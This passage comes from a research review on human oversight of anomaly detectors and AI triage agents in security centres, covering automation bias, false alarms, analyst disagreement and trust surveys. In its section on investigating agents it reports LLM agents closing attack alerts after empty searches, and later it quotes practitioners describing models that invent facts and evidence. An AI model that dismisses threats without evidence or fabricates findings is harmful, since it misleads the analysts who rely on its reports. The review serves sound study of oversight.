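*Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* found a similar trade-off in X-ray security screening. The study compared inspectors' decisions on 33,819 images with those of a detector, and an expert settled the disagreements. The detector caught 840 prohibited items that inspectors had cleared, and inspectors caught 339 that the detector had cleared. Skipping the images that the detector cleared would have removed 61% of the inspectors' work but missed those 339 items, about 4% of the 8,627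 found. The study had no random assignment, but it shows that even the weaker of two reviewers can catch many of the items the other misses.

Closing emails automatically also means the team can't tell what the agent misses unless analysts check a random sample of the closed emails. They would probably catch more attacks if they didn't see the agent's verdict, because the control group caught 83% of the planted misses and the aware group only 54%. But the control group called 35% of the correctly cleared emails malicious, so someone would have to check the results carefully.

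### The same pattern in other experiments

The phishing trial fits a wider pattern in which people with an AI system do better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and the AI system alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

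On average, people and AI systems together did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The result depended strongly on which was better at the task: the combination beat both by an average of 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI system by 0.54 when the system was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

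| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision, even if the AI system was better.

The phishing agent resembles the fake-review case. A detector whose alerts are mostly false is closer to the bird case, if the analysts can tell real alerts from false ones. Because of these differences, the average across all the experiments is a poor prediction for any particular team.

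The size of the average loss is also uncertain. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper about supervising AI systems, points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination, because the better of two measured scores is more likely to have been raised by luck, and a team usually doesn't know in advance which of the two will be better.

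More recent experiments had much the same results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI system alone, so the 0.35 figure comes from a small and possibly unusual group of experiments. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

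In the newer analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The earlier one included only three experiments that divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. Closing "harmless" emails automatically is a division of this kind. The link between dividing the work and better results is only a correlation, though, and a division helps only if each side gets the part it does better.

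### Frequent false alarms

Designers usually set alarms to go off at the slightest sign of danger. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that this produces many false alarms, which can make people respond more slowly or less often. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect, and Axelsson expected it among security staff.

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested the effect of the false alarm rate on people recruited through a university's computing courses and IT security office. Each of the 51 people in the analysis judged 50 alarms about "impossible travel", in which two logins to one account come from cities too far apart to travel between in the time available. False alarms made up 50% of the alarms in one group and 86% in the other. The table shows medians.

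| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 83% | 86% |
| Precision | 80% | 33% |
| Total time | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The differences in precision and time were significant, but the difference in recall was not. Layman and Roden suggest that precision may have been lower because people who saw few real attacks did not learn to recognise them, or because they escalated doubtful alarms to be safe.

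Precision would have fallen even if people had behaved the same way, because the second group had fewer real attacks to find. Applying the first group's average error rates to the second group's alarms gives a precision of 31% to 39%, depending on which published averages are used. The share of alarms that people judged correctly was almost the same in both groups, at 75% and 76%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that false alarms slow people down than that they impair judgment. Even the delay could arise simply because false alarms take longer to judge.

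Each person in the second group saw only seven real attacks, so the experiment could have missed a moderate drop in recall. Recall may also fall further when attacks are much rarer. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. If the same happens with emails, analysts at work would miss a larger share of attacks than those in the phishing trial, where a fifth of the emails were malicious.

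Knowing how reliable an alarm is doesn't always lead people to the best response. Layman and Roden cite experiments in which people learned that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time and responded to about that share of alarms. If an alarm is right 75% of the time and people can't check it, responding to a random 75% of alarms is correct 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time, while responding to all of them is correct 75% of the time.

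The evidence on false alarms is also mixed outside security. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving simulator studies in which people ignored warnings that were often false, and others in which the rate of false alarms made little difference. In its own second experiment, people ignored both reliable and unreliable warnings.

People may stop checking a very reliable detector. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people noticed more of an automated system's failures when it failed more often. Even then, they noticed fewer problems than people who did the task by hand. Improving a detector therefore reduces the number of mistakes it makes, but analysts may miss a larger share of them.

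### The effort of disagreeing

People may also accept a machine's answer because rejecting it takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the answers themselves, and four of the seven that counted towards the results were wrong. When workers marked an answer as wrong, half of them also had to type in the correct figure.

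Workers with the extra task rejected fewer answers, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct answers. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for workers without it, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for workers' age, attitudes and other characteristics.

That change could matter a great deal in anomaly detection, because missed attacks and false alarms have different consequences. If escalating an alert requires a long report and dismissing it takes one click, analysts will probably dismiss more real attacks. Requiring a reason for each dismissal would tend to make them dismiss fewer. The size of the effect may differ, since most of the answers in this experiment were wrong and most of an analyst's alerts are harmless.

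The workers' success also depended on the kind of error. They caught 82% of miscopied numbers and 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. Having someone check a detector won't help much with mistakes that the person lacks the knowledge to see.

Suggestions can also discourage people from looking for what the machine missed. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), experts marked medical terms in clinical notes. For multi-word terms, median recall was 31% among experts with suggestions and 64% among those without. Yet the experts with suggestions believed they had been more thorough, so their own reports would have been a poor guide to their over-reliance.

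### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is to have people judge an item before they see the detector's output. Kunar tested this on 20 students with no medical training, who searched mammograms for cancers that had been edited into the images. One image in ten contained a cancer. Of the images with cancer, 60% had a red box marking the cancer, 20% had a box in the wrong place, and 20% had no box. A quarter of the images without cancer also had a box.

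Each student saw 1,000 images with the boxes visible from the start. For another 1,000, they answered first, then saw any box and could change their answer. Answering first reduced the share of cancers missed from 29% to 21%, with no significant change in false alarms.

The improvement came from images where the box was in the wrong place. When the box was in the right place, students who judged first missed more cancers, even though they saw the same box before their final answer. Judging first is therefore most useful with a detector that often marks the wrong place, and could do harm with one that rarely does.

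Kunar also tried showing the boxes only on request. Students asked for them on 34% of images. Misses rose from 26% with automatic boxes to 32% with optional ones, while false alarms fell from 30% to 17%. Making a detector optional can therefore reduce over-reliance partly because people use it less.

Judging first has other drawbacks. Every item needs two decisions, and people may become attached to their first answer, as the radiologists in the knee-scan study seemed to. They may also take less care with that answer. Kunar cites eye-tracking research in which people searched less of an image when they knew a computer would mark it afterwards.

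Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, studied whether some people resist wrong advice better than others. They asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify aircraft, then gave them advice and let them change their answers. They compared the cadets' results with those from 702 members of the public of similar age and education. On the easier rounds where an AI system gave the advice, cadets followed it to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

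The cadets' training may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to West Point, and they surveyed the cadets three years after the public. All participants answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether answering first helped. Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people whose first answer was already right.

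Telling people about a detector's errors had a limited effect in an experiment on finding naval mines. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had 70 people search sonar images with a detector that was right 83% of the time. In some rounds, the detector gave more false alarms but missed fewer mines, and half of the participants were told when this changed. Those who were told trusted the detector more and were more consistent in how readily they reported a mine, but they were no better at distinguishing mines from other objects.

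After some practice, people were right 84% of the time without the detector and 81% or 82% of the time with it, so greater trust in the detector did not mean better detection.

Several other remedies made no clear difference. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people used a program that recommended manoeuvres. Those who could see more of how it worked followed its wrong advice 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Beck and colleagues offered half their workers a chance to win a bonus for accuracy, which had no effect. They also made the AI's first three answers either all right or all wrong, but this didn't change how well people checked the later ones. Workers who had been sceptical of AI in an earlier survey caught more errors, but nobody has shown that making people sceptical would have the same result.

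*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports that some experiments show automation bias and others show little or none, with no agreed explanation. It also describes customisation bias, a risk with tools that analysts can adjust. People may trust such a system too much because they mistakenly think its output reflects their own input. None of the experiments described here tested this.

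Another way to avoid over-reliance is to hide the AI's verdict from people and combine the two judgments afterwards. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Society, describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups that combined doctors' and AI systems' answers were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone, because the two made different mistakes. A security team could do the same with flagged alerts, using the two independent verdicts to decide which to investigate first. It couldn't do this for every event, because analysts would then have to review all the events the detector is meant to filter out.

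## Observation of detectors and analysts at work

Experiments can isolate the effect of a verdict or a heatmap, but they leave out much of an analyst's job, such as the constant queue of alerts, the colleagues who disagree and the months without a real attack. Few researchers have studied detectors under those conditions. In their May 2026 survey of security alert screening, Ndichu and colleagues found that only 9 of 87 core studies used real operational data or a working deployment. Another 65 relied on public benchmarks, and 13 on simulations or very limited data.

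The researchers who wrote the survey took part in four of the nine studies. Of the other five, one measures alerts without testing any tool, and another is a trial in which Microsoft evaluated its own assistant with 149 novice analysts. None of the nine covers tools that combine several alerts into an account of one attack, although these make up the largest group in the survey, with 30 studies.

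### Tools tested on real alerts

A single security event often contains too little information to show whether it is a threat. In *DEEPCASE*, van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues therefore look at the events that came before it. A neural network learns which earlier events matter most, and the program groups events with similar histories. The analyst labels a whole group instead of each event.

Ndichu and colleagues report that DeepCASE cut analysts' workload by 90.53% on real company data and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. The saving depends on events being grouped correctly, because one wrong label affects every event in the group. The program also has little data when a team first installs it, and an attacker could in theory insert harmless events to disguise the history of a harmful one.

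Tao Ban, one of the survey's authors, led two of the other studies. The first, from 2021, tested a system that combined a machine-learning filter with a visual display. On the most critical class of alerts, the system had a recall of 99.598% and a false positive rate of 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. Axelsson's imaginary site needed the same rate, but for events in raw logs, whereas Ban's team started from alerts that other tools had already raised. The second study, from 2023, drew on several detection systems and cut false positives by 53%. Neither result shows how long the benefit lasts. Ban's team didn't follow the second system over time, and it tested the first at a single organisation, using features it has not published.

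In a field study, Singh and other researchers collected 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one security centre sent to GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, over ten months. The most common use, at 31% of queries, was to understand, analyse or write computer commands, and 22% were for writing or editing text. Analysts mostly used the model to make sense of what they were looking at, and seldom to decide whether an alert was real. They averaged about seven queries each per month, and 41% of conversations were a single exchange, so for many analysts the model was an occasional aid. The researchers did not measure whether it improved the analysts' decisions.

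### How many alerts come from attacks

The earlier figure of 0.01% for the share of alerts linked to true attacks comes from a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million alerts that the centre's network monitor raised between April 2018 and July 2022, and matched them with the security team's reports on successful attacks.

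The monitor raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day for a team of nine, or roughly 2,700 to 15,000 per person if divided equally. Since 2020, though, the centre has handled some of them automatically, for example by blocking the address they came from.

There were 11 successful attacks in the period, or about one every five months. One attack can set off many alerts. In November 2021 an intruder got into a server through a badly configured database, then used the server to scan other computers and guess passwords. This produced about 1,100 alerts, of which 1,069 were for the same kind of login attempt. Only one alert concerned the intruder's own address, and the rest came from the server after the intruder had taken it over.

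As in Axelsson's calculation, the base rate depends heavily on the unit. About 1 alert in 10,000 came from a successful attack, but there was only one successful attack for every 10.5 million alerts. The base rate also depends on what the team wants to find. At least 27% of the alerts came from failed attacks, so the precision of this alert stream is at least 27% if those count as anomalies of interest and about 0.01% if they don't. Another 49% were benign triggers, meaning that the rule matched what it was written to match but the activity had a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule might flag an outdated version of Java that the organisation keeps because an old system needs it.

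Some of this burden is fairly simple to reduce. According to *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of detection rules at a security centre, rules create significantly more work when they don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones or don't limit repeated alerts. Better rules reduced the centre's workload without losing coverage, and the detectors didn't have to learn from analysts.

Even a tiny error rate can matter when attacks are this rare. If DeepCASE's 0.001% error rate is a share of all events, and 0.01% of events belong to attacks, the errors could affect up to a tenth of attack events.

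False negatives were a problem at Illinois too. Four of the 11 attacks could not be detected from the network alerts, so a perfect reviewer of those alerts would have found at most seven, or 64% (95% confidence interval 31% to 89%). Yang and colleagues could not examine the centre's other alerts, such as those from monitors on individual computers. Some attacks may also never have been discovered.

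Yang and colleagues studied 20 years of successful attacks and found that the team detected 66% of them on the day they happened. The investigations took 53 days on average, and 65% of the attacks needed more than one analyst. Sorting alerts is therefore only a small part of the work a real attack causes, and analysts get little practice at doing it successfully because real attacks are so rare.

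### When analysts disagree

Most field studies treat the analysts' verdicts as the truth. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, could compare verdicts on the same alerts. They worked with an Indonesian telecommunications company whose analysts had given a verdict on each of 74,909 alerts. Half of the verdicts were "threat", a share thousands of times higher than at Illinois, partly because the company's monitoring system had already filtered the raw traffic.

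Ghifiardi and Rachman removed the verdicts and detector scores from 6,002 alerts and asked four of the company's analysts to judge them afresh. The analysts could escalate an alert, dismiss it or ask for more information, and made 13,798 decisions in all. An isolation forest or a second model had ranked some of the alerts highly. Another 2,000 were a random sample of the rest, and three analysts judged all of these. The table compares their decisions with the original verdicts, in which 49.6% of the sample were threats.

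| Analyst | Share escalated | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62.2% | 79.7% | 99.9% |
| B | 17.2% | 13.9% | 4.8% |
| C | 24.2% | 51.3% | 25.1% |

Analysts A and B must have disagreed on at least 45% of the alerts, because that is the gap between their escalation rates. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the matches that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

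Kappa measures how much analysts agree beyond what chance would produce. If analyst A escalates 62.2% of alerts and analyst B independently escalates 17.2%, both will escalate 10.7% and neither will escalate 31.3%, so they will agree on 42% of alerts by chance. That level of agreement gives a kappa of 0, and full agreement gives 1. The average for the three analysts was −0.021, so one analyst's decision was practically no help in predicting another's.

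Only 48 of Analyst B's 344 escalations (14%) were threats according to the original verdicts, whereas picking alerts at random would have given a precision of about 50%. B probably had a different idea of what deserved escalation, since careless guessing would not produce a result so far below chance.

The working conditions may explain part of the disagreement. Sessions lasted about 45 minutes. If each covered one set of 2,000 alerts, the analysts had an average of about 1.35 seconds per alert, so they must have sorted many in bulk. The result is better evidence about quick triage than about careful investigation.

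The original verdicts are not a firm standard either. The company's monitoring system puts each alert in a category, and the category alone predicts the verdicts with an AUROC of 0.995. The categories may be extremely good, or the analysts may simply have followed them. Ghifiardi and Rachman suggest that someone may also have revised the categories over the years to fit past verdicts. On a set of 3,027 alerts, the fourth analyst's verdicts matched the original ones almost perfectly, which is hard to explain unless both sets of verdicts followed the same rule.

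The study's main question was whether analysts are more precise on alerts that both models select. Precision was 72.7% on those alerts and 62.1% on the random sample, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.42). Only one analyst judged the selected set, and escalated 22 of its 149 alerts. Ghifiardi and Rachman put the power of the comparison at about 0.18, so it would miss a real effect of moderate size about four times out of five. The data also contain an unexplained conflict. The paper reports elsewhere that every alert both models selected was a threat, but according to the same verdicts only 39.6% of this set were threats.

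Analysts agreed more on the sets that one model had selected, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.42. Ghifiardi and Rachman take this as a sign that a ranked queue helps analysts be consistent. But a different pair of analysts judged each set, so the difference in agreement could come from the analysts.

Disagreement like this would be a serious problem for a detector that learns from labels. In Siddiqui and colleagues' simple update, an "anomaly" label raises the scores of similar items and a "normal" label lowers them by the same amount. Suppose 100 similar alerts arrive, the analysts label them at the rates in the table, and every alert they don't escalate counts as normal. If A is on duty, the detector receives 62 anomaly labels and 38 normal ones, so similar alerts move up the list. If B is on duty, it receives 17 anomaly labels and 83 normal ones, so they move down. The ranking would then depend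 on who is on duty, and collecting more labels would not solve this because the analysts are applying different standards.

Disagreement also makes a detector's measured accuracy hard to interpret, because the same detector can score differently depending on whose labels are used. A detector that flagged exactly the alerts A escalated would have a precision of 80% by the original verdicts. If B's and C's decisions were unrelated to A's, its precision would be about 17% by B's labels and 24% by C's.

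Analysts can agree much more closely than this. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) had five security engineers at Amazon label 794 simulated incidents, and the engineers agreed on 94.2% of the decisions, with a kappa of 0.87. They had much better evidence, because the incidents were staged and the designers knew what had happened. A second engineer also reviewed the first one's label, which tends to produce more agreement than two separate judgments. A team that wants to train a detector on its own labels can measure how closely its analysts agree by giving two of them the same few hundred alerts.

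In 2016, Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues described *AI²*, an early security system built around such labels. An unsupervised detector picks out unusual activity, analysts label it, and the system trains a classifier on the labels to improve the next selection. On 3.6 billion lines of real logs, they reported a detection rate 2.92 times that of the unsupervised detector and less than a fifth as many false positives. Together those changes would raise a precision of 1% to about 13%, a large gain for analysts even though most alerts would still be false. But the comparison was with a detector that had no labels, so it doesn't show that this was the best way to use them. The detection rate also covers only the attacks that somebody knew about, as with any real log.

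### Expert feedback in astronomy

Astronomers have used the same kind of loop to make discoveries that other people can check. The SNAD team, mentioned earlier, searches the archives of the Zwicky Transient Facility, a camera in California that repeatedly photographs the sky. *Coniferest* (Kornilov, Korolev and colleagues, 2024) describes the team's software. A program summarises each object's changes in brightness as a list of features, and an isolation forest ranks the objects. An expert opens the top one in a web viewer, which shows its light curve, the original images and any matching catalogue entries. The program then re-ranks the objects to fit the expert's yes-or-no judgement.

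The re-ranking uses either Active Anomaly Discovery or the team's own PineForest. To decide which trees to discard, PineForest gives each one a score:

tree score = total depth of the labelled normal objects − total depth of the labelled anomalies

Depth is the number of cuts the tree needs to reach an object's final box. Suppose the expert has labelled one anomaly and one normal object. A tree that isolates the anomaly after 2 cuts and the normal object after 8 scores 8 − 2 = 6. A tree that needs 7 cuts for the anomaly and 6 for the normal object scores 6 − 7 = −1. The program discards the lowest-scoring trees, for example 90% of them, and keeps those that already separate objects as the expert does.

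The first large search found the 104 supernova-like objects mentioned earlier. Other catalogues already listed 47 of them as supernovae or candidates, and Pruzhinskaya and colleagues reported the other 57 as new. The team later looked for superluminous supernovae, a rare and much brighter type that astronomers can't yet fully explain. They started PineForest with eight confirmed examples and inspected 120 candidates from about 14 million objects. Eight of the candidates, or one in 15, looked like superluminous supernovae, which is a very high rate for something so rare, and two of those were previously unreported.

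Success is easier to confirm here than in a security centre. The 47 known objects are an independent check, because other astronomers had identified them without SNAD's detector. The team can also test whether a light curve fits a physical model of an exploding star. Unlike attackers, stars don't change their behaviour to avoid detection. The survey data are also public, so anyone who doubts a find can look at it, whereas security teams rarely share their logs.

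Many of the finds remain unconfirmed candidates because an explosion in an old survey has usually faded, and astronomers can no longer take the spectrum needed to identify it. The team also cannot calculate its recall because, as Kornilov and colleagues point out, nobody knows how many interesting objects real data contain. They instead measure success by the number of objects an expert approves within the review budget.

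That number can also be high without feedback, so the loop's value can only be measured by comparison. Semenikhin, Kornilov and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison in *Real-bogus scores for active anomaly detection*, with a real expert and 67 million objects. They ran the isolation forest three times with different random trees, with and without feedback, and the expert inspected 100 objects each time. The table shows how many of the 100 were artefacts, such as satellite tracks and camera faults.

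| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Total of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 11 | 48 | 22 | 81 |
| Feedback | 27 | 59 | 12 | 98 |
| No feedback, artefact score added | 10 | 34 | 14 | 58 |
| Feedback, artefact score added | 3 | 21 | 15 | 39 |

Feedback alone led to more artefacts in two of the three runs, even though Active Anomaly Discovery had made gains on most benchmark data. A likely reason, according to Pruzhinskaya and colleagues, is that artefacts are so varied that rejecting one kind does little to remove the others.

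In the last two rows, each object has one extra feature, an estimate of how likely it is to be real. The estimate comes from a classifier that Semenikhin and colleagues trained on 3,311 objects the team's experts had labelled over six years. With this feature, some boxes in the forest contain mostly artefacts, and feedback can push all of them down the list at once. The best results therefore came from using old labels to build a better feature and new labels to adjust the ranking.

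Three runs are very few when the counts vary from 3 to 59. The expert also answered "yes" to every real object, however ordinary, so the test measures how well each method avoids bad data, not which one finds the most interesting objects.

### Agents that investigate alerts first

In security centres, language-model agents have begun to take over part of the investigation. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe how researchers took jobs as entry-level analysts at a university's security centre to learn what the work involved. Much of it was repetitive. For each alert they had to look up addresses, search several log systems that didn't work together, and write a report. They built an agent that does the lookups and searches and drafts the report. An analyst then checks the draft and can send it back with further instructions.

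Two researchers tried the agent on eight real alerts, handling each alert once with it and once without. They report that the agent reduced the time by about 40%, but the published times add up to 105 minutes without it and 68 with it, a reduction of 36%. The order made a great difference:

| Order | Average time by hand | Average time with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| By hand first (4 alerts) | 15 min 54 s | 6 min 56 s |
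| Agent first (4 alerts) | 10 min 24 s | 9 min 59 s |

Each method took less time when it came second than when it came first, because the researcher already knew the alert. First attempts took 15 min 54 s by hand and 9 min 59 s with the agent, a saving of about a third. This saving is plausible, but there were only four alerts in each group, and the people who did the timing had built the tool.

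*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, October 2026) used a much larger test to measure how often such agents are wrong. The test replayed four days of recorded activity, including a staged attack. Each agent received one alert at a time, searched the logs for evidence, and either closed the alert or passed it to an analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack.

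| Agent | Attack alerts missed | Alerts passed to analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Five common designs | 40.4–70.2% | 8.5–14.0% |
| The new design, AIDA | 3.1% | 18.4% |

All the agents ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so agents built on current models may well miss fewer attacks. The pattern of mistakes is therefore more instructive than the exact rates. The five common designs often took an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless, though the agent may only have looked in the wrong place. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. Asking an agent to review its own answer introduced more errors than it fixed. In one design the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and in another it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

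AIDA splits the work between several agents. One gathers evidence and gives a verdict. A second, which doesn't see the first one's reasoning, looks for weaknesses in the verdict. A third makes the decision and requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. In one case, the first agent classified seven logins to an email account within three minutes as an attack. The second pointed out that there were no failed logins and that an email program reconnecting would look the same, and the third closed the alert.

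The third agent correctly overturned 31 verdicts, all of them false alarms. Like the human reviewer in the two-stage calculation, it raised precision but recovered no missed attacks. The higher recall must have come mainly from how the first agent gathers evidence. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, that agent alone caught 92.6% of the attack alerts, the same share as the complete system.

AIDA passed 230 alerts to analysts, of which 218 came from the attack and 12 were false alarms. It closed the other 1,017, including 7 from the attack. An analyst who reviewed only the 230 could correct the 12 false alarms but would not see the 7 missed attack alerts. Checking 100 of the closed alerts at random would give about an even chance of finding at least one of those 7.

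The agent caught nearly all the alerts from the two stages of the attack that produced the most alerts, in which the intruder was probing websites, but missed four of the five from two rarer stages. One of those four came from the intruder's attempts to gain administrator rights, which a security team would particularly want to know about. Three of the seven missed alerts had log entries that differed from those of harmless activity only in details such as the time. To tell these apart, an analyst would need other evidence, such as whether anyone had planned maintenance that day.

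The balance would also change in a centre where attacks are rarer. AIDA wrongly passed on 1.2% of the harmless alerts. If that rate held at the Illinois centre, where 1 alert in 10,000 comes from an attack, analysts would receive about 280 to 1,600 alerts a day, and fewer than 1 in 100 of these would come from attacks. At the reported cost of 11 cents an alert, the agent would cost $2,600 to $14,600 a day. These figures are rough, because Illinois alerts may be easier or harder to judge than those in the test.

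Begimher and colleagues found a similar division of labour when they tested Amazon's own agent on their simulated incidents. It recognised 97.1% of the attacks but rejected only 73.4% of the false alarms, leaving the rest for people to deal with. They estimate that experienced analysts detect 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms, but those figures come from everyday operations, not the same incidents.

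It is still unclear whether analysts would correct an agent's remaining mistakes. AIDA keeps a full record of the evidence, the objections and the decision, which could help an analyst spot a weak argument. The record could also make a wrong verdict more convincing. In the phishing trial, the agent's verdicts led analysts to miss attacks. Tsegai and colleagues have not yet tested the record on analysts.

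## Interviews and surveys on trust

An analyst's trust in a detector partly determines whether they check its results, accept them unchecked or ignore them. Researchers study trust mostly by asking people about it. The answers can explain why analysts accept or reject a tool, but they are weak evidence of whether the tool helps analysts detect more anomalies.

### How researchers measure trust

Many researchers use a definition by Lee and See, who describe trust as an attitude: someone expects a system to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and a failure could hurt them. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, sort the ways of measuring it into three groups:

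- Self-report: people rate statements such as "I trust the agent", or answer an interviewer's questions.
- Behaviour: researchers record how often people use the system, act on its output without checking, or change their own answer to match it.
- Physiology: researchers track signals such as heart rate, eye movements or brain activity.

What people report can differ from what they do. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites an experiment in which people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability didn't match how they used it. Another experiment found a gap so large that the researchers called it the "trust reliance paradox".

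Behaviour is an imperfect measure of trust. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that two people can follow the same advice with very different opinions of it. An analyst with 200 alerts left at the end of a shift may accept a verdict only because there is no time to check it. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of 30 years of research, therefore recommends combining questionnaires with records of what people do.

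A higher trust rating is desirable only if the detector is accurate enough to justify it. Two teams could give the same questionnaire score and each act on 90 of every 100 alerts without checking them. If one team's detector has 95% precision and the other's has 20%, the first team will act on four or five false alarms and the second on 72.

### What makes an alarm credible

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who worked in security centres and interviewed 21 at seven centres, five of them in the UK. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and 18 agreed that detection needs a human in the loop. Respondents were much less sure about false negatives. Five agreed that their tools often missed events, six disagreed and nine were neutral. Analysts have little basis for judging this, because a missed attack raises no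 alert.

The paper's title comes from one senior analyst's estimate: "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". In the survey, one respondent reported 1 real threat per 100 alerts, and another reported 50 legitimate alerts per 200.

Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of these "false positives" were benign triggers, which are alarms set off by legitimate activity. One centre had a customer that sold "drop tables", apparently a kind of folding table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database. People use the term "false positive" differently, which may help explain why an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts didn't consider false positives a major problem.

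The interviewees most trusted alarms that combined several sources of evidence, especially when they had written the rules themselves for the network they monitored. They least trusted commercial detectors that gave a one-sentence description and did not disclose the reasoning behind it. Without that reasoning, the interviewees had to search the raw data to find out what had happened, and sometimes they took no action.

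Analysts may be right to prefer their own rules, since a rule written for one network probably fits it better than a general one. The interviews can't show whether analysts prefer these rules because they wrote them or because the rules are better.

Interviews also show why escalating an alarm isn't always a sign that an analyst trusts the detector. Some centres monitor other companies' networks for a fee, and interviewees said that analysts there pass on doubtful alarms because they fear fines or looking incompetent. A researcher who counted those escalations as signs of trust would overestimate how much analysts trust the detector.

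These findings are mostly about older, rule-based tools. Only two of the 20 survey respondents used tools based on machine learning. Interviewees' reasons for avoiding them included false alarms, a lack of past data to train on, and the absence of any body that could certify them for government networks.

### What practitioners delegate to language models

More recent research examines how far security staff trust language models. In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, presented at the SOUPS conference on usable privacy and security, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts rather than questioning people directly. The posts were written between December 2022 and September 2025 on three forums, and nearly all came from one large cybersecurity forum.

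Sorting and investigating alerts was the most common use in these discussions, appearing in 43% of the 325 posts about uses. But among posts from people who had adopted a tool, only 18% were about this, while 28% were about writing scripts and queries and 26% about reports and other documents. Nath and colleagues suggest that people adopt language models first for tasks they control and can easily check.

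Many contributors to the posts wanted a model to gather information and suggest explanations while a person made the decision. Only five posts described fully automating whole classes of routine work. In one, a security chief said the system could cut computers off from the network and disable suspicious accounts.

The table shows the opinions behind this caution.

| Topic | Positive posts | Negative posts |
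|---|---|---|
| What the tools can do | 174 | 97 |
| Speed and workload | 54 | 10 |
| Reliability | 3 | 55 |
| Security and privacy | 6 | 46 |
| Working without supervision | 6 | 41 |
| Cost | 5 | 30 |

People who complained about reliability mostly described models inventing facts, sometimes with invented evidence. Others worried about leaking company data, or asked who would take responsibility if a model missed an attack. Experiences varied widely. One analyst reported that triage time had fallen from about 45 minutes to less than two, while another contributor said their team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents.

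The count of 3 against 55 makes opinion look more one-sided than it was. Nath and colleagues classified praise for removing false positives under the tools' capabilities, although it is also a kind of reliability. People may also be more likely to write about a tool's reliability when it fails. The researchers couldn't verify anyone's job, and they warn that Reddit users tend to be more interested in new technology than most practitioners.

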